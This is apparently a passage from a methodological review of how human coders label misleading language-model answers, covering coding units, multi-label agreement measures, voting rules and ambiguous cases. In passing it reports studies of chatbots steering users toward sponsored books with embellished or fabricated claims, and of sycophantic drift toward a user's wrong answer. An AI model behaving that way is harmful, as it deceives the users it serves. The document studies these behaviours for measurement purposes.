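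Some of the increase can also come simply from using a larger unit. If two coders each flag a random 10% of the sentences in 45-sentence articles, they agree on 82% of sentences but on 98% of articles, because each coder flags at least one sentence in nearly every article. Alpha corrects for this chance agreement, but F1 does not. F1 rises partly because a whole article gives each coder more opportunities to use each frame, so the jump from 0.40 to 0.76 in English exaggerates the improvement.

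Higher agreement does not make an article label more accurate or the article a better unit. Merging sentence labels discards the information about where coders disagreed, which a researcher needs to revise the codebook. It makes sense to report agreement for the unit used to calculate the published prevalence, and also for sentences if the answer labels come from them.

### A sentence alone or inside its answer

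Two studies can both code sentences but show coders very different amounts of surrounding text. A sentence that calls a product the best value may look misleading alone but be fair if the next sentence warns that nobody knows what filter the product has. A sentence can also seem harmless alone but mislead because it contradicts or obscures something earlier in the answer.

Costello and colleagues showed coders each target sentence with the two sentences before it. This is enough to work out what "it" or "that claim" refers to, and it keeps the task short. It would be risky for labeling misleading answers, because coders would not see a caveat that came three sentences earlier or one sentence later. Missing those caveats would make the share of sentences labeled misleading too high.

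Studies of other kinds of text confirm that context changes labels, but they don't always find that it improves agreement. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), crowd workers rated how relevant and useful a dialogue system's replies were. They agreed significantly more when they saw more of the preceding dialogue, and the same reply received different relevance ratings depending on how much they had seen.

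*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared ratings of translations inside a complete document with ratings of segments from different translation systems mixed together, with no coherent document to follow. When people had the complete document, they agreed less about individual segments but more about the document as a whole. The paper suggests that a full document affects readers' segment ratings in different ways but leaves them with similar overall impressions. Agreement about whole documents was still low, with a best alpha of 0.186.

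Coders can agree closely when they see text in one format and still choose different labels when they see it in another. In *ConStance* (2017), coders judged the stance of the same tweets under six conditions that varied what coders could see about the author, such as earlier political tweets. Some kinds of context increased the number of tweets on which coders fully agreed, but the majority labels from all six conditions matched for only 43% of the tweets. Coders who see the same limited excerpt may agree because they all lack the same information.

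For misleading answers, the full answer is the better context unit, along with the question and any facts the model had. Whether an answer misleads depends on the impression it leaves on someone who reads all of it, so higher agreement is a poor reason to hide any of that text from coders. However, coders may let their opinion of the whole answer affect how they label every sentence, so that one blatant sentence makes its neighbors look worse.

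### Judging the whole instead of adding up the parts

So far, a fixed rule has derived each answer's label from the labels of its sentences or spans. Coders can also read the answer once and judge it as a whole. The two methods can disagree because an answer can mislead through its order and emphasis even when each sentence is fair, and an answer with one misleading sentence may correct it so clearly that no reader is deceived.

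*Entity-Level Sentiment* (Rønningstad, Klinger and colleagues, 2024) compares sentence labels with whole-text labels in 412 Norwegian reviews of music, films, restaurants and other subjects. For each person or organization in a review, a coder separately labeled the attitude toward it in the whole text and in each relevant sentence. The researchers then averaged the sentence labels and compared the average with the overall label. When they used only the sentences that named the person or organization, the average matched for 70% of those with a positive overall label and 55% of those with a negative one. When they used all the sentence labels, it matched in 87% of all cases, including neutral ones.

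The missing information was often in a sentence about something else. Praise for a film can reflect well on a director whom the sentence never names. The remaining 13% is harder to explain, since it remains even when every sentence label is included. Some of it may come from the averaging rule, which gives a passing remark as much weight as the reviewer's final verdict. A sum of misleading sentences would have the same flaw if it counted a vague "may" as heavily as a decisive omission.

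Coders agreed no more on whole texts than on sentences. Rønningstad and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.71 for whole texts and 0.72 for sentences, but these figures compare each coder with labels that the project leader settled after seeing the majority vote. Among the five coders themselves, kappa averages 0.56 for whole texts and 0.63 for sentences. This contrasts with the rise in agreement in the temporal-framing study, where nobody judged the whole article separately.

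The study closest to labeling model answers is about medicine. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real patient questions, each with one answer by physicians, one by GPT-4 and one by a Llama model. Six physicians, three per answer, rated the answers both as wholes and sentence by sentence, with each target sentence highlighted inside the full answer. They rated correctness, relevance to the question and communication of risks.

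| Judgment | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement using sentence ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges reflect two ways of handling the sentence ratings, keeping them separate or merging them into an answer label. Coding by sentence raised agreement on correctness, which a coder can check one statement at a time, but lowered it on relevance, which depends on how the parts of an answer work together. Agreement on risks was low throughout. Bologna and colleagues suggest that risks are inherently difficult to judge because coders have to consider what the answer should have contained. Labeling misleading answers poses both difficulties, because checking an unverified claim resembles rating correctness and noticing an omission resembles rating risks.

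The gain for correctness needs some caution because the coefficient, Randolph's kappa, assumes that coders who guess use every category equally often. It therefore stays high when almost all the labels are the same, as they were here, with sentence-based correctness scores between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. The kappa of 0.90 shows that physicians agreed most sentences were correct, but it is little evidence of whether they could agree on which ones were not.

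Changing the unit also reversed a ranking. When coders rated whole answers, the physicians' answers had the lowest correctness score, at 0.78, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When coders rated sentences, the physicians' answers had the highest score, at 0.99, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues think that coders mistook length for quality when they rated whole answers. If so, coding by sentence is fairer. But a short answer may also leave out something important, and a coder can lower the rating of the whole answer for this even if every sentence in it is correct. The study cannot separate these explanations, and the second would favor rating whole answers when the goal is to label misleading ones.

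*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods for checking 120 long summaries against their sources. Some coders rated each summary as a whole. Others judged whether each clause was supported, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between coders averaged 14.0 points for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause-based scores. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

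Part of this improvement is arithmetic, because averaging many yes-or-no judgments cancels out isolated mistakes, whereas two coders who differ by one step on a five-point scale are at least 20 points apart. The largest drop, from 18.5 to 6.8 points, was for summaries of science fiction stories, where Krishna and colleagues reused whole-summary ratings from an earlier project. For biomedical articles, where they collected both sets of ratings themselves, the drop was from 11.8 to 7.3 points. The averages also cannot show whether coders would agree under an "at least one" rule, where a single mistake can decide the result.

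Both studies also tried to save work by coding only some of the text. The physicians took 460 seconds to rate an answer sentence by sentence and 239 seconds to rate it as a whole, but ratings from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings from six. Coding a few sentences is suitable for estimating an average rating but can easily miss rare misleading sentences. If one sentence in a 20-sentence answer is misleading, a coder who reads three random sentences has a 15% chance of including it. If four are misleading, the chance of including at least one is 51%. Partial coding would therefore underestimate the share of answers that contain a misleading sentence, especially for models whose misleading answers usually contain only one.

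No published study seems to have had people code the same model answers for misleading content both sentence by sentence and as a whole. The studies above concern sentiment, medical quality and support from a source, and the whole-text labels for temporal framing and *RAGTruth* are derived from labels on smaller units. It is therefore unknown how often an answer misleads as a whole without containing a misleading sentence, or how often readers would consider an answer fair even though it contains one. To find out, researchers would need one group of coders to judge whole answers and another to label every sentence of the same answers in context. If the same coders did both, flagging a sentence would probably influence their judgment of the whole answer.

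## Coding several tactics in one answer

Whichever unit coders use, a single piece of text can mislead in several ways. The vacuum-cleaner answer contains all four tactics in the scheme by Liang and colleagues (empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering). A codebook can require one dominant label, a yes or no for each tactic, or every label that fits.

### What each design records

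| Design | Record for the vacuum-cleaner answer | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant label | Paltering | The other three tactics |
| Yes or no for each tactic | Yes to all four | That "may meet" occurs twice, and which tactic matters most |
| Free set of labels | Whichever tactics the coder notices, such as weasel words and paltering | Whether the coder rejected the other tactics or overlooked them |

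Coders can assign a dominant label quickly, and ordinary kappa can measure their agreement on it. But the codebook needs a rule for choosing the dominant tactic, because without one, two coders who notice the same four tactics can still choose different labels. The label is paltering if the rule is to choose the most harmful tactic, but weasel words, which occur twice, if it is to choose the most frequent.

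Asking about each tactic separately takes longer but makes coders consider all of them. Coders who choose a free set of tactics may stop after the most obvious one. If a researcher later turns the free sets into yes-or-no columns, an overlooked tactic and a rejected one both become a no, so papers should report which question the coders answered. In the main study by Liang and colleagues, each participant made only one judgment, so an opinion about weasel words could not affect the same person's verdict on paltering. However, no coder produced a full set of labels to compare with another's.

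Data on memes suggest how many labels each design discards. In *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021), coders marked passages that used any of 20 persuasion techniques in the text of 950 memes. Counting each technique at most once per meme gives 1,642 labels, while counting every marked passage gives about 2,100. More than half of the difference comes from loaded language, which appeared in 489 memes but 761 passages. For smears, the two counts are nearly equal (263 and 266). Recording only the dominant technique in each meme would have kept at most 950 of the 1,642 labels, or 58%.

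Coders can also label each passage separately. Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, did this for factual errors in 4,000 model answers to Arabic questions, because one answer can contain several unrelated errors. Of the 1,789 answers with an error, 396 (22%) had more than one marked passage. Labeling by passage reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because one passage can still contain two tactics.

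### Agreement between sets of labels

Suppose coders A and B each assign a set of tactics to six answers, starting with the vacuum-cleaner answer. The labels are invented.

| Answer | Coder A | Coder B | Jaccard distance | MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weasel words, empty rhetoric, unverified claim, paltering | Weasel words, empty rhetoric, unverified claim | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Weasel words | Weasel words | 0 | 0 |
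| 3 | Paltering | Empty rhetoric | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Empty rhetoric, unverified claim | Empty rhetoric, unverified claim | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | None | None | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Weasel words, empty rhetoric | Weasel words, unverified claim | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Average | | | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Exact match is the strictest comparison, and these coders match on three of the six answers. Exact match gives answer 1, where they share three labels, the same score as answer 3, where they share none.

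The Jaccard distance gives partial credit. It is one minus the intersection over union used earlier for words, now applied to labels:

Jaccard distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In answer 1, the coders share three of the four labels that either used, so the distance is 1 − 3/4. MASI, short for "measuring agreement on set-valued items", adds a factor M:

MASI distance = 1 − M × |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label that the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. MASI therefore penalizes disagreement less when one coder noticed less than the other (answer 1) than when each coder saw something different (answer 6). Both formulas divide zero by zero when neither coder assigns a label, so researchers have to decide how to treat such answers. Here the two empty sets count as identical.

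Krippendorff's alpha can use either distance. Observed disagreement is the average in the last row. Expected disagreement is the average distance over all 66 possible pairs of the 12 sets, regardless of coder or answer. With Jaccard distance, observed disagreement is 0.32 and expected disagreement is 0.76, so alpha is 1 − 0.32/0.76, or 0.58. The next table compares this value with the alternatives.

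| What is compared | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Any tactic at all | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Weasel words | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Unverified claim | 5 of 6 | 0.69 |
| Empty rhetoric | 4 of 6 | 0.39 |
| Paltering | 4 of 6 | −0.10 |
| Whole set, Jaccard distance | – | 0.58 |
| Whole set, MASI distance | – | 0.52 |
| Whole set, exact match | 3 of 6 | 0.48 |

Six answers are far too few for a real test, but the same pattern could occur in a large sample. The coders agreed perfectly on which answers contain a tactic, yet coder B never used the paltering label. Answer 3 counts as agreement on "any tactic" even though the coders objected to different things.

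A single figure for the whole set does not show that paltering is the problem. Jaccard and MASI also give every label the same weight, so missing the paltering in answer 1 lowers the score as much as missing the empty rhetoric, which is far less harmful. Alpha for each label is therefore the most useful figure to publish, and a set measure can supplement it.

### The "any tactic" rate

Studies with several labels often lead with the share of answers that contain at least one tactic. Suppose four tactics each occur in 20% of answers. If they always occur together, 20% of answers have at least one. If no answer has more than one, the figure is 80%. If they occur independently, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. In general,

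"any tactic" rate = sum of the tactics' rates / average number of tactics in the answers that have any

The four rates add up to 80% in all three cases, and only the overlap differs. If researchers publish only these rates, readers can't tell where between 20% and 80% the share of answers with at least one tactic lies. A count of answers with one, two, three and four tactics would give them that share.

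The total also depends on the length of the codebook. Adding a fifth tactic that independently occurs in 20% of answers raises the total from 59% to 67%, although the answers have not changed. Removing one of the original four lowers it from 59% to 49%. Adding a category cannot reduce the total if coders apply the old ones as before. Splitting a category in two has no effect if the two parts together cover exactly what the original did.

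False alarms add up across labels just as they do across sentences. If coders have a 2% chance of wrongly applying each label to an answer with no tactics, and these errors are independent, they will give at least one label to about 8% of such answers with a four-label codebook and about 20% with an eleven-label one. Two studies' totals are therefore comparable only if they used the same list of tactics.

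Giving each answer only its dominant label avoids double counting but understates low-ranked tactics. Suppose four tactics each occur in 20% of answers, independently of one another, and the codebook ranks them paltering, unverified claim, weasel words, empty rhetoric. Coders would then record paltering in 20% of answers, unverified claims in 16%, weasel words in 13% and empty rhetoric in 10%. The total of 59% correctly gives the share of answers with at least one tactic, but empty rhetoric appears half as common as paltering only because it ranks last.

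### Finer categories

Long lists of categories also tend to lower agreement. Two coders who choose the same narrow category also agree on the broad one that contains it, so splitting a category cannot increase raw agreement. Splitting lowers raw agreement when coders who agree on the broad category choose different narrow ones. Kappa usually falls too, but less predictably, because splitting also reduces the chance agreement that kappa corrects for.

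Bekhouche and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 for whether an answer contained an error, 0.86 for five broad types of error, and 0.80 for 22 narrow types. Some of the narrow types are similar, such as an unsupported claim and an "over-specific addition", which gives more detail than the evidence supports.

One expert per subject labeled the answers, and two research assistants then reviewed the labeled records, so these figures do not measure agreement between two people coding blind. Accepting a narrow type that someone else chose is probably easier than choosing it from a list of 22, so independent coders might show a steeper decline. The figures for types also cover only records with type labels, so the drop from 0.86 to 0.80 is a better guide to the effect of finer categories than the drop from 0.92.

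In *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026), a user insists on a wrong answer about an image, and the model reasons in writing before it answers. Three authors independently coded 200 responses, judging whether the final answer was sycophantic and whether the reasoning was. Fleiss' kappa was 0.87 for both judgments. When coders considered the reasoning sycophantic, they also chose the stage at which it first drifted toward the user's answer: reading the image, deriving a result, expressing doubt, acknowledging the user's belief, or committing to an answer. Pairs of coders agreed on the stage in 55 to 62% of cases, with Cohen's kappa between 0.35 and 0.46.

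Part of this drop comes from a change in the cases compared. The yes-or-no figures cover all 200 responses, including many that both coders found free of sycophancy, while the stage figures cover only the 60 to 67 responses that both members of a pair considered sycophantic. The published figures imply that kappa would be about 0.65 for every pair if all 200 responses counted and "no drift" were a sixth category. Using only the responses both coders considered sycophantic, as Islam and colleagues did, is the better test of whether coders can tell the five stages apart, but the drop from 0.87 to between 0.35 and 0.46 then doesn't measure the effect of finer categories alone.

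The single-label rule may also have lowered agreement. If a model wrote, "You may be right, so I'll look at the picture again," the sentence would defer to the user, express doubt and return to the image, but the codebook would allow coders to record only one of these. Marking yes or no for each stage would have let them record all three.

Low agreement on a codebook with many categories can have causes other than coders confusing the categories. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* covers eight styles, including rumor, satire and framing, but coders judged only whether a text fitted its assigned style and never had to choose among the eight. For this judgment, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.27 across pairs of coders. It was similarly low, at 0.25, for whether the text preserved a given false fact, which does not involve styles. The number of styles therefore cannot be the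 main reason for the low agreement.

(The same paper gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 for both questions, compared with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24 and 0.26. With three coders per text and unordered labels, the two coefficients should be almost identical. The alphas may treat the three possible answers (yes, unclear and no) as points on a scale.)

It is not known how well people agree when they code from a very long list of tactics. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) used language models rather than people to code 41 persuasion strategies, and they found no study of human agreement on a task of that size.

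### An eleven-label codebook

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, marked each of eleven labels yes or no. In their experiment, people chose an e-book using a chatbot or an ordinary search page. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, and some versions of the chatbot were told to steer people toward them. With the basic version of these instructions, 61% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22% on the search page.

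The coding unit is the chatbot's description of one book. A reply can praise the sponsored book and talk down the other four, so a label on the whole reply would not show which book received which treatment. To develop the labels, two researchers wrote free-form notes on a few conversations, compared their notes and grouped similar remarks. They repeated this with new conversations until the categories stopped changing, then separately coded 75 new descriptions.

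The last column of the table shows how many descriptions both coders flagged and how many only one flagged. These counts follow from the published agreement and validation figures.

| Label | What it covers | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Both / one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | More enthusiasm than the catalog supports | 100% | 1.00 | 13 / 0 |
| Social proof | Popularity as a reason to read the book | 98.7% | 0.85 | 3 / 1 |
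| Personalization | A link to the user's stated tastes | 97.3% | 0.91 | 13 / 2 |
| Embellishment | Praise from critics or readers that the catalog cannot confirm | 96.0% | 0.82 | 8 / 3 |
| Hard fabrication | A positive claim that the catalog contradicts | 100% | 1.00 | 2 / 0 |
| Sponsorship legitimization | Sponsorship as a sign of quality | 100% | 1.00 | 1 / 0 |
| Active hedging | Caveats or warnings that dampen interest | 92.0% | 0.82 | 22 / 6 |
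| Understated description | Flat text that gives no reason for interest | 84.0% | 0.67 | 23 / 12 |
| Negative contrast | An unfavorable comparison with another recommended book | 98.7% | 0.88 | 4 / 1 |
| Negative embellishment | Criticism from readers or critics that the catalog cannot confirm | 97.3% | 0.74 | 3 / 2 |
| Negative fabrication | A negative claim that the catalog contradicts | 100% | Undefined | 0 / 0 |

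The boundary between embellishment and fabrication is the codebook's most useful feature for research on misleading answers. Coders compare each claim with the book's catalog entry, which lists its rating, number of reviews, genres and original description. If the entry supports the claim, neither label applies. If the entry neither supports nor contradicts a claim about how critics or readers received the book, such as "Critics consider this a must-read," the claim is embellishment. If the entry contradicts the claim, it is fabrication, as when the chatbot gives a book rated 3.6 a rating of 4.5, or says that thousands of readers agree when the book has 12 reviews. Minor rounding does not count as fabrication.

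Under this rule, coders don't have to guess what the model intended or research the book's reputation. An embellishment may therefore be true, since critics may consider the book a must-read. The label depends on what is in the catalog. In the vacuum-cleaner answer, calling option B popular would be embellishment if the product list had no customer ratings and fabrication if it showed very poor ones. Embellishment is also narrower than the unverified claims of Liang and colleagues. A statement that a book offers great lessons for aspiring writers is not embellishment, because it concerns the book's content rather than its reception.

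A description can receive any combination of labels, but the codebook prevents some double counting. A single claim about a book's reception cannot be both embellishment and fabrication, although a description with two such claims can receive both labels. Coders apply the social proof label when a description uses real popularity as a selling point, and they label invented popularity as embellishment or fabrication.

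Salvi and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.87, which gives each label equal weight however rarely it occurred. Kappa was 1.00 for positive amplification, where both coders flagged the same 13 descriptions and cleared the other 62. It was also 1.00 for sponsorship legitimization, but they flagged only one description, and kappa would have been 0 if one coder had missed it. For hard fabrication, kappa would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.66 if one coder had missed one of the two cases. Understated description has the lowest kappa, but the coders flagged it often enough to show that they applied it differently.

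Neither coder found a negative fabrication, so the formulas for kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both divide zero by zero. The paper leaves kappa undefined but sets alpha to 1.00 by convention, because the coders agreed on every description. Including this value raises the average alpha from 0.87 to 0.88. The coders may be good at recognizing negative fabrication, but this can't be tested on a sample that contains none. If the 75 descriptions were a random sample, the true rate of negative fabrication could be as high as about 4%.

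Average raw agreement was 96.7%, mostly because the coders agreed on which labels did not apply. Each coder made 825 yes-or-no decisions, eleven for each of 75 descriptions, and both said no in 706 cases. At least one said yes in the other 119, and both did in 92 of these (77%). The remaining 27 disagreements were spread over somewhere between 12 and 27 descriptions, so the coders agreed on all eleven labels for only 64% to 84% of descriptions.

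An "any tactic" rate would have been almost useless for this codebook. Language models labeled the full set of conversations. In the basic steering condition, positive amplification was 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books, so at least about 96% of sponsored descriptions received a label. Many descriptions of other books would also have counted because they included a caveat or were flat. Salvi and colleagues instead compared how often each label applied to sponsored and other books. Active hedging was 55 points less common for sponsored books, and this gap predicted people's choices better than the gap for any other label.

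## Ambiguous answers, voting rules and coder error

An agreement figure measures how much coders agreed, but to report how common misleading answers are, a researcher still has to decide how to count the answers that coders labeled differently. The best way to count them depends on why the coders disagreed.

### Three reasons for disagreement

The simplest reason is carelessness. One news article reported five holes-in-one on a single day of golf, which equaled a record. A model's summary wrongly said that one player had tied the record with his two. Three of the four coders put the sentence in a category for doubtful or harmless cases, a mistake that rereading the article would have corrected.

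A vague codebook causes a different kind of disagreement. The same article said that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary said that he had won the Masters six times. To a coder who knows that the winner gets the jacket, the summary's sentence looks supported. Another coder finds no mention of six wins in the article. Both have read carefully, and the codebook needs a rule on whether outside knowledge counts. After the rule is added, coders should relabel the answers it affects.

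Some text can be read in two ways. A third summary said that a chemical plant had moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". This is accurate if 2007 refers to the protests, but the source doesn't support 2007 as the year of the move. Rereading the summary won't settle which reading is correct, so the researcher needs a way to record such cases.

All three examples come from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can find out which problem they have by saving the first-round labels and then showing each coder the other's label and reasons. A coder who withdraws a label probably made a slip. If both coders keep their labels, their reasons should show whether they disagree about what the rule means or what the text means. Some coders will change their labels just to be agreeable, so it helps to tell them that they may keep their original ones.

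An answer can mislead because it can be read in two ways. The claim that option B "may meet" the shopper's requirement is accurate if it means that nobody knows, but a reader may take it to mean that option B probably does. Yi's definition compares the reader's likely conclusion with the evidence, so coders should judge the reading an ordinary reader would choose. If they excluded such sentences as ambiguous, they would miss some of the misleading content the study is meant to count.

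### Separate classes for unclear sentences

Ding and colleagues built VeriGray, a set of 2,044 sentences from 412 model-written summaries, to separate unclear cases from plain errors. It measures faithfulness, meaning whether a sentence follows from the source. This is a narrower test than whether a sentence misleads, because a faithful sentence can still mislead by omission.

Coders follow a decision tree. They first ask whether the sentence states any fact, then whether the source alone supports or contradicts it. If the source does neither, they search the web. A sentence that follows from the source plus outside knowledge gets its own class, and coders have to cite a reliable page for it. If outside knowledge doesn't support the sentence either, it counts as fabricated. Coders label a sentence ambiguous only if different readings lead to different outcomes in the tree.

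About 74% of the sentences were faithful, 15% were unfaithful (contradicted or fabricated), 9% needed outside knowledge, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. For GPT-5, 6% were unfaithful and 16% either needed outside knowledge or were ambiguous. The table shows the unfaithful rate under different ways of counting those two classes. No model had more than 16% of its sentences in these classes, which limits the ranges.

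| Middle classes | All models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as faithful | 15% | 3% | 6% | 32% |
| Dropped | 17% | 3–4% | 7% | 32–38% |
| Counted as unfaithful | 24–25% | 3–19% | 22% | 32–48% |

The three named models rank in the same order under every rule, but GPT-5's rate more than triples from the first rule to the last. The first rule best fits a study of misleading answers, since most readers would not be misled by a true statement about the Masters. The paper should still report the size of the middle classes, because readers may prefer another rule.

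A second coder reviewed each label after the first had assigned it, so the data don't show how consistently two people would apply the tree independently.

### Looser middle categories

VeriGray took its source texts from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), in which 11 coders, most of them specialists, marked passages in summaries by ten models. They used two middle labels, benign and questionable. A benign passage clearly departs from the source, but it is true or sensible enough that a reader would accept it. A questionable passage is one that different people may label differently. Anything worse is labeled unwanted. Each summary took the worst label given to any of its passages.

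The published percentages match counts out of 61 summaries per model. The rates are high because Bao and colleagues selected summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. The table's last column is calculated from the published rates and excludes summaries whose worst label was benign or questionable.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three labels | Middle labels dropped |
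|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% | 59% | 66% | 60% |
| Phi-3-mini | 64% | 74% | 79% | 75% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than Gemini 1.5 Flash when only unwanted passages counted, but much worse when every departure from the source counted. The worst label was benign in 13 of Claude's 61 summaries, compared with 4 of Gemini's.

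Dropping the middle labels also puts Claude behind, at 75% to 60%, though it may seem the cautious choice. It removes 21 of Claude's summaries, none of which contained an unwanted passage, and 8 of Gemini's. Dropping unclear cases amounts to assuming that they would have split between good and bad in the same proportion as the rest, which penalizes a model whose unclear cases are mostly harmless additions.

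Coders agreed less when the middle labels, benign and questionable, were included. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for consistent versus unwanted summaries, 0.679 when benign ones counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable ones formed a third class. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the two middle labels was low. They also report that alpha could be as low as 0 before the coders discussed their labels, and they attribute this to how easily even experienced people miss an error.

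Ding and colleagues object that the definitions are too vague to apply consistently, because a coder has to guess whether readers would welcome an addition or whether other people would disagree about it. Two of their examples also show that a unanimous vote does not prove that a text has only one reading. All the coders accepted a summary that dated a book prize to 2014, although the source said only that the prize was in its 46th year. They unanimously rejected a sentence about a Russian jet in Syrian airspace, although the source's phrase "its airspace" could refer to more than one country. These cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such mistakes occur.

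Different definitions can also produce very different rates for much of the same material. FaithBench found unwanted passages in 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, while VeriGray found only 3% of the model's summary sentences unfaithful. VeriGray's summaries average five sentences, so at that length and rate, at most about 15% of summaries could contain an unfaithful sentence. Some of the gap may come from the choice of texts, since VeriGray left out the shortest ones.

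### Agreement on what is ambiguous

In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had professional linguists look for ambiguity in meeting summaries. A sentence counted as ambiguous only if the source allowed several plausible readings and these led to different verdicts on faithfulness. This restriction is useful because many sentences have two readings that deserve the same label.

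Koupaee and colleagues found 131 ambiguous sentences out of 770, or 17%, compared with less than 1% in VeriGray. The difference is probably mainly due to how they define ambiguity. Their 16 types of ambiguity include inferences that a reader cannot trace directly to the source. These implicit inferences account for 29% of their cases, and Ding and colleagues would usually have classed them as supported or as needing outside knowledge.

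Two linguists judged each sentence, with a kappa of about 0.40. If each labeled about 17% of sentences "ambiguous", they agreed on only a third of the sentences that either of them flagged. An "ambiguous" label therefore doesn't remove disagreement from a study, since coders also disagree about where to apply it. Kappa rose to about 0.73 after two experts reviewed the responses and settled the labels. Koupaee and colleagues treat this rise as a sign that adjudication is important, but the higher figure doesn't measure agreement between people working independently.

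They also found that automatic evaluators matched the human labels better without the ambiguous sentences. Removing hard cases usually improves agreement, and the improved figure applies only to the cases that remain.

### Voting rules

When several coders label every answer, a voting rule can merge their labels without discussion. Suppose three coders read 100 answers. All three flag 10 of them as misleading, two flag another 10, only one flags another 20, and none flags the other 60.

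| An answer counts as misleading if | Prevalence in this example | Share of misleading answers caught | Share of sound answers wrongly labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three coders flag it | 10% | 34% | 0.1% |
| At least two flag it | 20% | 78% | 2.8% |
| At least one flags it | 40% | 97% | 27% |

Prevalence differs by a factor of four between voting rules, although the labels are the same. Raw agreement between pairs of coders is 80% and Fleiss' kappa is 0.44 whichever rule the researcher uses, so readers can't tell from these figures which rule it was.

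The last two columns give each rule's results for coders who each catch 70% of misleading answers and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, with independent mistakes. The any-flag rule misses few misleading answers, but false alarms add up over coders just as they do over sentences. With ten such coders, at least one would flag 65% of sound answers. A unanimity rule produces few false alarms but misses many misleading answers, since all ten coders would flag only 3% of them. Under either rule, results from studies with different numbers of coders are not comparable. A majority rule is less sensitive to the number of coders, but researchers still have to decide how to treat ties if that number is even.

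Liang and colleagues had ten people judge each answer for each tactic and counted a tie as a yes. If each person is equally likely to say yes or no, the answer has a 62% chance of receiving the label under this rule, compared with 38% if ties counted as no. The tie rule makes little difference for clear answers, but many answers in that study were not clear.

### Keeping the votes or settling on one label

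A researcher can also publish the individual votes. A majority vote gives the same label to an answer that three coders flagged and one that two flagged, although the second is more doubtful. Other researchers can use the individual votes to apply a different rule or study only the clear cases. Averaging the votes also avoids a cutoff. In the example, coders cast 70 of 300 votes for "misleading", or 23%. If the coders resemble real readers and report their own impressions, that figure estimates how often a reader would find an answer misleading.

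The argument for adjudication is that votes mix real differences of opinion with slips. If one coder notices a false figure and two overlook it, the figure is still false, and the split vote reflects their oversight. In the propaganda study by Da San Martino and colleagues, coders kept just over half of the passages that only one person had marked. A majority vote would have discarded all of those passages. Three votes are also too few to measure a split in opinion. If half of all readers would flag an answer, three coders will all agree about it a quarter of the time.

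But adjudication can hide real disagreement, and it gives a lot of weight to whoever decides. For misleading answers, it is safest to correct obvious slips and then leave the remaining disagreements in the data. The researcher can still choose a single label for the headline figure if they also make the first-round votes available. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) takes a step in this direction. It labels an answer by its worst sentence but also releases the sentence labels, so that others can combine them differently.

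### Recomputing the result for each coder

A simple check is to repeat the main calculation using each coder's labels alone. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Belief* for a small experiment on false notices, such as invented deadlines and fees. Two models received a notice, and then a user asked for practical help in a situation it covered. In some conversations, the model had first read a warning about deception, with an example. Coders who didn't know which conversations included the warning graded each reply 0 if the model did not act on the notice, 1 if it endorsed the notice as fact, and 2 if it gave an instruction that would cause the user a loss.

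The main result was an odds ratio, calculated by dividing the odds that a model acted on the notice when there was no warning by the odds when there was one. Grades 1 and 2 both counted as acting. The ratio was 3.97 with adjudicated labels, 3.50 with the first coder's labels and 3.09 with the second's. All three were statistically significant, so the conclusion that the warning helped does not depend on one coder's judgment.

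This check is limited because two people graded replies from only one of the two models, so half of the data in the comparison is identical in all three calculations. The number of replies is also small. The odds ratios match a count of 8 of 20 warned replies acting on the notice after adjudication, compared with 9 for the first coder and 10 for the second.

The adjudicated estimate is the largest of the three, although Kanaan and colleagues describe one of their rules as conservative. Under this rule, if the two coders disagreed about a reply and the adjudicator did not see it, the reply received the lower grade. A lower grade makes the apparent effect smaller if the reply is from the group without the warning and larger if it is from the group with the warning. Whether the rule is conservative therefore depends on how the disputed replies are divided between the groups.

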